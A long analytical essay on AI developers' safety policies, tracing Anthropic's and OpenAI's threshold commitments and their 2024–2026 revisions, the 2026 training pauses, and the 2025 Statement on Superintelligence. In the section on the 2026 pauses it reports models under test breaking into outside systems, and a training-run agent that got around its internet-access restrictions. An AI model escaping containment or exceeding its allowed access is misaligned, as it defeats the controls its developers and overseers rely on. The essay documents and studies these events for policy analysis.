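Anthropic's 2024 revision weakened several features that had made its first policy easy to check. A model that could copy itself and operate alone would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically. It would instead prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. The company also extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety margin. It reported that its latest tests had been three days late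 and that some had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that the policy needed more flexibility.

In 2024 Anthropic made one change that was arguably stricter. Its staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. That put the burden of proof on the developer, as critics of tripwires had wanted. But outsiders can check a score against a published pass mark more easily than they can judge an argument, and everyone who made or accepted the argument worked for Anthropic or sat on its governing bodies.

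Anthropic made two of the 2025 revisions shortly before it activated ASL-3, the first real alarm. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Under the old rule, the definition of ASL-4 would have been due when it activated ASL-3 less than two months later. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic explained that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. That reason is plausible, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it in the same month it had to meet the standard.

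The competitor clause changed over the same period. The 2023 exception covered only extreme emergencies. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the U.S. government. The new clause covers ordinary competitors and is much closer to the one METR recommended in 2023.

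OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but the company added one in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI would decide whether it had met these conditions.

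All of this was public when the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, so it could have influenced the people who wrote and signed the statement. Anthropic's version 3.0 could not have, because it appeared four months later. If the failure of tripwires led to the call for a ban, it must have been through weaknesses already visible by October 2025, such as the competitor clauses, the undefined higher levels and the companies' control over their own rules.

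### What replaced the pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic opened its policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence. Anthropic remained committed to its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do, but it turned most of its stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. One of those requirements was security roughly good enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights.

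In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which rivals' behavior would affect its own:

- If Anthropic clearly leads and has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
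- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the situation that most worries people who fear a race. If Anthropic and two rivals are a few months apart and one rival is careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay, because it has no clear lead and cannot say that every competitor is safe. Anthropic would also need to know a great deal about its competitors' unreleased models and private precautions, and it admits that it often won't have the information to tell whether a situation applies.

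"Highly capable" is also a very high bar. In February 2026, it meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model that could help a novice make a bioweapon would trigger ASL-3 protections but neither promise of delay.

Anthropic twice revised this threshold because it proved hard to define. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research has plausibly caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic illustrates the second test with a baseline in which developers' computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective computation grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' growth in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

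Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the second test measures the overall pace of progress. If progress from other sources slowed and AI tools only made up the difference, the threshold would not be crossed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without them. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. But the company could come to depend heavily on AI systems for research before anything in its policy changed.

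Version 3.3 made the threshold for new kinds of weapons more specific. The February threshold covered any model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts create a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, a model has to be able to replace scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts in the world. Anthropic said this better matched the threat it was concerned about. The new threshold is probably harder to meet, though it also lowers the scale of harm to about that of COVID-19.

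Anthropic has replaced the pause with risk reports, published every three to six months. They cover its released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and they explain why the company thinks the benefits justify continuing. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic also has a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished the system in October 2026, nearly three months early.

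### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the danger to the world depends on all developers together, so if one stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic knew about this problem in 2023, when it chose a much narrower exception than METR suggested. In 2026, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

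The thresholds had also proved much less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not say the danger was low, but passing them did not prove it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ended, newer models were available. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

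That defeated one of the main purposes of the 2023 policy. Anthropic had hoped that the whole industry would respond when a model reached a threshold, and that by the time models became really dangerous, governments would help with safeguards no company could build alone. But governments acted slowly, and politicians had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The most demanding security standard in a study by the research organization RAND, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought that would betray the policy's purpose.

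Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, said Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach abilities requiring protection against government hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be the same, and he did not think that would be a good decision for Anthropic. He also said the old policy gave staff an incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because the consequences of crossing one were so drastic.

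This incentive is the strongest argument against the old design. A tripwire depends on honest testing, but the more a result would harm the company, the more pressure falls on the people who interpret it. Removing the consequences relieves that pressure but also removes much of the reason to fear a bad result. The alternative is to have someone outside the company interpret the tests, as Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 with their shared auditor.

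Karnofsky also argued that a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded in the current political climate, and that some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. He accepted that stopping alone could be right in some circumstances, but did not think anyone could reliably specify them in advance. He said a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of RSPs. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards and to test practices that laws could later require. He thought good targets were ambitious but achievable, like the classifiers and unlike protection against the best government hackers.

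### The charge of a broken promise

Many readers thought Anthropic had broken its word. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus resisting the Sirens. They had offered it as proof that Anthropic could be trusted while it competed at the frontier. Another critic said people had made career decisions based on the promise. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but critics had expected it to adjust the safeguards, not remove the if-then structure.

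Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He had expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change radically, and he wished the original had not so strongly implied a commitment to pause unilaterally. Even the critic who remembered the conversations about the mast said that Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent. In his 2024 Carnegie paper, Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses in case rivals raced ahead.

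The dispute over Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* was sharper, because its title had come to sum up what supporters expected. Critics quoted his 2023 assurance that Anthropic had made clear when it would pause. Hubinger answered that the policy had stated the conditions clearly, and that whether the company might later change them was a separate question. A critic replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time, and that the real condition had always been whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea.

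Hubinger had always said that RSPs would work by turning into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely and thought people should give the strategy less weight. He described version 3.0 as a shift to a different strategy based on transparency. Another participant in the discussion told a longtime critic of RSPs that the critic's view had held up better than his own, and said he planned to write about why he had been wrong.

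The participants agreed that strong regulation had not come, but drew opposite lessons. The critic thought the safety community had put most of its people and money into tests and company commitments when it should have asked governments to limit computing power directly. Karnofsky thought the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause, because he had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs. Neither could show what would have happened if the community had directed its effort differently.

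Readers also objected to the reasoning about rivals. One argued that a company that keeps pace with its most reckless competitor is no longer cautious, because "cautious" describes what a developer does. Another pointed out that signatories of the EU code of practice already have to judge a model's risks acceptable before they continue, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that binding rules never came. Karnofsky agreed that companies cannot be trusted to decide alone, and other readers said Anthropic should therefore say this much more loudly.

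Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in their own names, gave a more favorable assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first they disliked the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny, and that an actual pause would signal serious danger. A risk report that admits a high risk and then justifies going ahead would, they argued, attract much less attention.

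After studying the new policy more closely, they became more positive, in particular because they thought the roadmap and the risk reports would make Anthropic more transparent. The lost promise also worried them less than others, since they had already thought a pause unlikely and the 2024 clause had made the promise conditional. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind; keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause when the time came, with a strong incentive to understate the extra risk; or drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place, and that no other leading company gave such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed.

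Williams and Freund were still concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of its reports. They worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks, many modeled on Anthropic's, might copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency. They thought that if only regulation can solve the problem of rivals, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They would also have liked small commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals.

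The texts support part of the critics' charge. Anthropic's promise to pause was close to unconditional until 2024, and the company still called its policy a commitment after adding a clause that let it follow careless rivals. But it added that clause in a public footnote 16 months before version 3.0. The 2026 revision made the weakness obvious and went further, replacing a rule that had an exception with one that applies only in favorable circumstances.

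The argument was still going in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitment among his reasons to doubt the company. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Anthropic's statutory documents are separate from its RSP, so California's fines for breaking a framework do not necessarily cover the RSP's more ambitious promises. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to the company's Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepted that they had been costly, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

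### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers stopped some training after models under test broke into outside systems. Those break-ins had led to no major consequences by the end of November, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In early August, while dealing with the first incident, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra and paused internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter controls. This comes closest to a tripwire working as intended, because OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development at the Critical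 level. But the announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered the incident, so it is impossible to tell whether the threshold alone would have prompted the pause.

The order of events in the following weeks suggests it would not have stopped much. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and began releasing the model on 3 September. Critical is the highest rating in OpenAI's framework, and it led to limits on who could use the model's most dangerous abilities.

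Then, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and afterwards paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, but in both accounts the cause was something models had done. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had added enough safeguards, so the company would decide when to end the pause. Reuters reported a week later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. In 2023, Hubinger had said nobody knew how to run good tests of how a model behaves.

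Anthropic also made changes after its own models gained access to outside systems. In August it halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

The companies' thresholds mostly concerned what a model could do, such as helping someone make a weapon. The incidents showed that models under test could get out of environments meant to contain them. The threshold closest to this danger in Anthropic's first policy was for models that could operate and copy themselves without help, but the company had demoted it to a checkpoint in 2024.

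Anthropic's delay in November had neither kind of trigger. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's statement that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to it. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before pretraining its next model, and moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety work, set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect model weights, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

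Nothing in Anthropic's policy appears to have required this in November. The leading American labs were so close together that Anthropic could hardly claim the clear lead that would have obliged it to delay. It relied instead on the discretion it had spelled out in April 2026, when it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. The 2023 policy would have required it to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind.

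Anthropic's October roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, because measures against dangerous releases may not be enough if research itself moves too fast (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Amodei has said that in January he will review the delay and extend it if he is not satisfied with the progress. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince him.

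## What led to calls for a ban on superintelligence by 2025?

Most of the people who wrote the ban proposals of 2024 and 2025 had already rejected tripwires, or asked for something close to a ban, in 2023, so their support for a ban did not come from disappointment that companies had loosened their tripwires by October 2025. They found a much larger audience in 2025, when AI companies began to advertise superintelligence as their goal.

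### The companies' goal

The Future of Life Institute's reason for the Statement, given in a preamble that Mowshowitz reproduced, was that many leading AI companies had the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. One signatory, who had worked in AI for more than thirty years, gave the same reason in an article published by both Stuff and Asia Times. The signatory wrote that superintelligence had become "a concrete engineering goal" and that hundreds of people had signed in response. This explanation for the turn to prohibition has more direct evidence than any other.

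In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI now knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, and was starting to aim beyond it, for superintelligence. In June he described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. That summer Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created the division Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone.

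The ambition was older than the announcements. OpenAI's leaders had written about governing superintelligence in May 2023, and Aguirre (2025) pointed out in *Keep the Future Human* that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started out with the aim of building AGI. The announcements therefore explain the Statement's timing and vocabulary better than they explain why anyone wanted a ban. The announcements also attracted people with other worries. In Chase Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising, and said this was what big technology companies meant by "superintelligence".

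A government proposal had a similar effect. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aguirre responded that the program would barely speed up American companies that were already spending all they could, would prompt China to copy it, and would make an international agreement much harder to reach. He proposed an Apollo program for controllable AI instead.

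### Stalled regulation

Governments discussed catastrophic risk at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit, and focused it on investment and adoption. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

Aguirre published his essay less than a month later, but only the timing connects it to Paris. His complaints about regulation were about the Trump administration's repeal of the 2023 executive order, AI companies' opposition to California's SB 1047, which he considered a mild bill, and the three and a half years the EU took to bring its AI Act into force. He concluded that regulation might come too late and recommended starting with stricter liability, because courts can apply it before anyone has written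 detailed technical standards. Slow lawmaking therefore shaped his choice of legal tools, but he argued on other grounds that superintelligence should be off limits.

Stalled regulation did not persuade everyone to support a ban, and Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson from it. A ban needs more political support than a safety-testing law, so anyone who saw SB 1047 fail would need another reason to think legislators would accept one. Aguirre expected that support to come once more people understood what the companies were doing, which he thought would take either intense campaigning or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster".

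The Statement's mix of left and right had a precedent in American politics earlier in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Progressives had fought the measure alongside conservatives such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon, who signed the Statement three months later. The measure's defeat may have encouraged calls for a ban on superintelligence, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

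### Shorter forecasts

Aguirre's essay relies heavily on how soon AGI might arrive. He reported that forecasters with good records gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50 percent chance within two to five, though they defined it differently. He expected runaway AI progress once AI systems could do AI research as well as people.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an example of that runaway. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a person. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into one year.

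Progress at ten times the usual speed would be a problem for tripwires. From 2024, Anthropic allowed at most six months between full rounds of tests. If a company waited that long, five years' worth of progress would happen between rounds. It would have to test far more often and write new safeguards just as fast.

Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon are a good reason to prohibit it in advance, and Aguirre used them that way. But they don't explain where the demand to halt AI came from, because Yudkowsky, Leahy and others already wanted a stop in 2023.

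### Distrust of company promises, and the polls

The same objection applies to disappointment with company policies. In October 2023, within weeks of Anthropic's first RSP, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) called voluntary commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. Nobody had yet seen how a company would behave when a model reached a threshold. Miotti's distrust came from the incentives he thought companies had, and the weaker policies of 2024 and 2025 could only confirm it. The preamble to the Statement does not mention company policies.

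Aguirre raised a more basic objection than broken promises, writing that developing systems and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe "is a dangerous road". Once a company has paid for a system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it. He also thought that safeguards against misuse missed much of the harm. Refusal training may stop a model from helping to make a poison, but it will not stop companies from using models to replace their staff or gather economic power, because the maker intended these uses.

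In September 2023, 63 percent of Americans in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Since that majority already existed two years earlier, it does not explain why the call for a ban came in October 2025. Public opinion may explain the form of the call, because the Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the Statement and made public support a condition for lifting the ban. Here too, the evidence is mostly the order of events, although Aguirre did cite public opposition to smarter-than-human AI in his essay.

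### Four texts on the way to the Statement

Campaigners published several detailed proposals in the year before the Statement.

| Text | What it would forbid | For how long | What would lift the ban | Pauses and company policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI, October 2024 | AIs that improve other AIs, can break out of their environment or have no set bounds; general ability at a superhuman level | At least 20 years | No fixed test; the plan's last phase is research toward powerful AI under human control | Calls on governments to act, not companies |
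| *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre, March 2025 | Models above 10^27 computing operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | No end date | An international agreement to raise the cap | Begins with a pause; calls built-in safeguards "woefully inadequate" for AGI |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Superintelligence, by any method | No end date | By implication, methods and understanding far beyond today's | In related work, a short pause prepares a long moratorium |
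| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Whatever governments agree is unacceptable | Not stated | Not stated | Would enforce companies' existing commitments |

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, grew out of Miotti's 2023 paper, which proposed a multinational consortium for advanced AI, a worldwide cap on training computation, and a rule that developers must show in advance that an experiment's risk is acceptable. *A Narrow Path* arranged similar ideas in three phases. Countries would first pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and only then develop the science needed for transformative AI that people can control.

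Some readers supported the aim but found the conditions too burdensome. One argued that forbidding AIs to improve other AIs would add little safety, and that lawmakers would either reject the rule or weaken it until it had no effect. This reader wanted a version with more measures triggered by events, much like tripwires.

Aguirre endorsed *A Narrow Path* but thought his own plan needed less political will. His training cap would leave existing AI alone because, unlike the March 2023 letter's limit, it was higher than the computation used to train any model at the time. He still called his first step a "Pause". The American government would ask every company that operates in the United States or uses American-made chips not to exceed the cap. Like a company with a competitor clause, the United States could lift its pause if other countries refused to do the same.

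Within a year, developers would have to register large runs, and chip makers would have to build in controls so that big clusters need regular permission to keep computing. A treaty and an international agency would follow. Aguirre thought this was feasible because one company makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another makes most of the chips.

He admitted that the cap would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms needed 2.5 times less computation each year, as one study found for image recognition, then after five years a developer could match a given model with nearly 100 times less computation. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap, but could raise it if developers offered something like a mathematical proof of safety.

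For models below the cap, Aguirre proposed triggers based on whether a model was strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would need an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough, before releasing a model strong in two of these. For a model strong in all three, the developer would need government approval before training and a guarantee of bounded risk before release. These rules would put the burden of proof on the developer, as critics of RSPs had demanded in 2023.

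Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went further in their book. They argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. They wanted an international authority to monitor advanced chips, and suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside its supervision. The first article of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, would commit countries not to develop or seek to develop superintelligence, and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Countries would also try to preserve the benefits of other AI.

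MIRI's *Summary* of its report on AI governance describes a short pause, in one country or several, that gives governments time to set up a stable moratorium. It considers starting the pause without waiting for a "warning shot", because the first serious event might be the fatal one. MIRI saw a pause as the first stage of a ban, whereas Hubinger's plan used it to wait for safeguards. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty idea, cites American and Soviet arms control, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a model for the bargain, since countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept access to nuclear power.

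MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* came out in November 2025, after the Statement. It makes a case to readers who reject the book's near-certainty by asking how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is only 10 percent. That estimate is much easier to defend than near-certain extinction, and much closer to what many signatories of the Statement believed.

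Unlike all of these, the Global Call for AI Red Lines sought to prohibit particular uses and behaviors of AI. Released on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York, with the support of more than 200 prominent people, it urged governments to agree on the prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. It left the list to negotiation but suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or allowing systems to copy themselves without permission. It proposed limits that would build on the companies' voluntary commitments, so it draws on the tripwire as much as on the ban. Hinton, Bengio, Harari and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed it and then signed the Statement a month later.

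### Sharing the fear but rejecting the ban

Hendrycks and his co-authors agreed with most of the warnings about the danger. They thought that if people let AI systems run AI research at full speed with the best existing safeguards, loss of control would be "highly likely and the default". But they rejected what they called the moratorium strategy, a term they used for both an immediate halt and one that begins when a test finds a hazardous ability.

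Hendrycks and colleagues' main objection was that armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. A country that stopped when its model learned to hack would be giving up a weapon without knowing whether its rivals had done the same. They saw no way to verify a treaty, and expected states to abandon one that had no threat of force behind it. They also doubted that fear of losing control of AI would hold leaders back. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton accepted a risk of at most three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but officials who believed that falling behind meant defeat might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI.

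Hendrycks and colleagues proposed deterrence instead of a ban, and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state raced to build superintelligence, others would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. States would announce in advance how they would escalate and would place data centers away from cities. Like a ban, this was meant to halt dangerous AI, but by force and one project at a time. Yudkowsky had also proposed strikes on data centers as a last resort, but as part of a treaty, which this plan did not include.

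The two sides disagree most about verification. Aguirre thought governments could verify a limit through the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted states to track advanced chips, using location features built into the hardware, but their aim was to keep the chips from terrorists. Tracking chips that well would give states part of what a treaty needs. They would still have to find out what a rival's chips were computing, which is harder and would require the rival's consent. In June 2025 Meta hired Wang, Hendrycks's coauthor, to lead its new superintelligence division.

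Others rejected a ban because they did not share the fear behind it. Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized the 2023 letter, and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. If they are right about the pace, the emergency that tripwires and bans are meant to address will not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that limiting advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and make society more fragile, and they preferred to strengthen defenses against particular harms.

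### A camp that was already there

Hubinger and Karnofsky, the best-known advocates of triggers, had not publicly switched to supporting a ban by October 2025. Campaigners also continued to make their argument after the Statement appeared. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", meaning that societies should develop the ability to restrain AI and use that ability if the evidence of danger grows stronger.

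The prohibition camp, by contrast, has had continuous membership since 2023. When Leahy and Gabe complained that almost nobody would publicly call for a stop, they named Yudkowsky and Soares, who published their book two years later, as the two clearest exceptions. Miotti worked for both ControlAI and Leahy's company, Conjecture, when he wrote his 2023 paper. The comment under Hubinger's post signed aaguirre, apparently by Aguirre, already rejected the idea that a pause should be presumed temporary.

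The Statement's two conditions for lifting the ban had a forerunner in the first wave of debate about RSPs. In an online argument with a defender of RSPs, a supporter of a pause suggested that development should resume only after a global consensus on a safety solution or a global democratic mandate. The defender did not trust the median voter to judge whether more scaling was safe, and preferred "rigorous technical standards". The supporter clarified that the consensus should be among experts. The Statement is stricter because it requires both conditions, while the supporter asked for only one. There is no evidence that anyone at the Future of Life Institute borrowed from this exchange.

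Contacts between the groups are easier to document. The Future of Life Institute invited Miotti onto its podcast to discuss *A Narrow Path*. Aguirre endorsed that plan in his essay, thanked Tegmark and several others for comments, and wrote that his views were compatible with the institute's but were not its official position. Seven months later he spoke for the institute at the launch of the Statement. ControlAI and the institute knew and influenced each other. MIRI reached a similar demand separately, through work that Yudkowsky began long before the pause letter.

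The institute did change its demand from a timed pause to a prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety described the Statement as building on both the pause letter and its own sentence on extinction. But the institute had never adopted tripwires as an alternative to a halt. Both of its demands were for a general halt, while the companies and METR developed conditional ones.

A person could belong to more than one camp. Bengio had backed both the pause letter and if-then commitments, and in the autumn of 2025 he signed the Red Lines call and the Statement. At the Statement's launch he still spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which he said required AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people.

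## What does the Statement on Superintelligence ask for, and how was it received?

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered it the same day. In 30 words, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in force until both of these exist:

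1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. "strong public buy-in".

In a context paragraph above the demand, the Future of Life Institute welcomes AI tools, which may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and contrasts them with the superintelligence that many leading companies want to build within a decade. The institute lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control to national security risks and possible extinction. Its stated aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety also used the phrase "common knowledge" to describe the aim of its 2023 extinction statement.

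### What the text settles and what it leaves open

The prohibition covers development, so a company that built superintelligence would violate it even if it kept the system in its own laboratory. In October 2025, no system came close to meeting the context paragraph's definition of superintelligence.

The institute did not define superintelligence consistently. Hardin's press release refers to "most cognitive tasks", while the statement's context paragraph refers to "essentially all", and the organizers told TIME that they meant a system that could surpass human performance on all useful tasks. *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, in Gizmodo, treated superintelligence as another name for artificial general intelligence. A model that beats every lawyer and programmer but cannot remember last month's work might count as superintelligence under "most"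 but not under "essentially all". The signatories signed the stricter wording, but anyone drafting a law would have to choose a definition.

The first condition for lifting the ban is that scientists agree developers *will* proceed safely, so a known safe method would not be enough if companies were likely to skip it. The institute doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or who decides whether they have agreed.

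Under the second condition, the ban would remain if scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public still did not want it. The 2023 letter objected to unelected technology leaders making such decisions, but it did not require public consent. The institute does not specify which country's public must agree, or whether a poll, an election or a vote in parliament would show that agreement.

The statement also does not specify an enforcer, a penalty, or the point at which ordinary research becomes development of superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who signed it, reads it to mean that, under anything like present conditions, nobody should be allowed to take an action that has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Applying that reading would require someone to estimate the chance before each large training run.

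Stuart Russell, another signatory, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers say could well cause human extinction. His description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". But a rule that forbids something until its makers meet a condition is both a ban and a safety requirement, so supporters could present the Statement as either drastic or modest.

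### What changed from the 2023 letter

The institute placed the burden of proof on developers in both texts. Most other parts of the text changed, and the evidence about why varies with each change.

| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 | Is the change a lesson from 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the halt | At least six months, plus a condition in another paragraph | Two conditions and no date | Inferred |
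| Target | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A kind of AI that nobody had built | Organizers gave another reason |
| Kind of halt | A pause by the labs, with governments as a fallback | A prohibition, addressed to nobody in particular | Partly, on Tegmark's account |
| Length | About a page, with protocols and a policy program | One sentence and a context paragraph | Organizers gave another reason |
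| Signatories | Mostly technologists and academics | Also clergy, royalty, military figures and politicians of left and right | Tegmark drew the contrast with the past |

Aguirre and Tegmark did not explain why the statement has no date in their launch interviews with TIME, the Associated Press and public radio. An obvious possible reason is that newspapers in 2023 repeated the six-month figure and dropped the condition. With no number in the text, journalists had to report a condition this time, though some reported only half of it. Bloomberg Law's opening, for example, mentions scientific consensus but not public buy-in. The open-ended demand may reflect an old conviction at the institute more than a reaction to the headlines, since the 2023 comment signed aaguirre had already rejected the assumption that a pause would be temporary.

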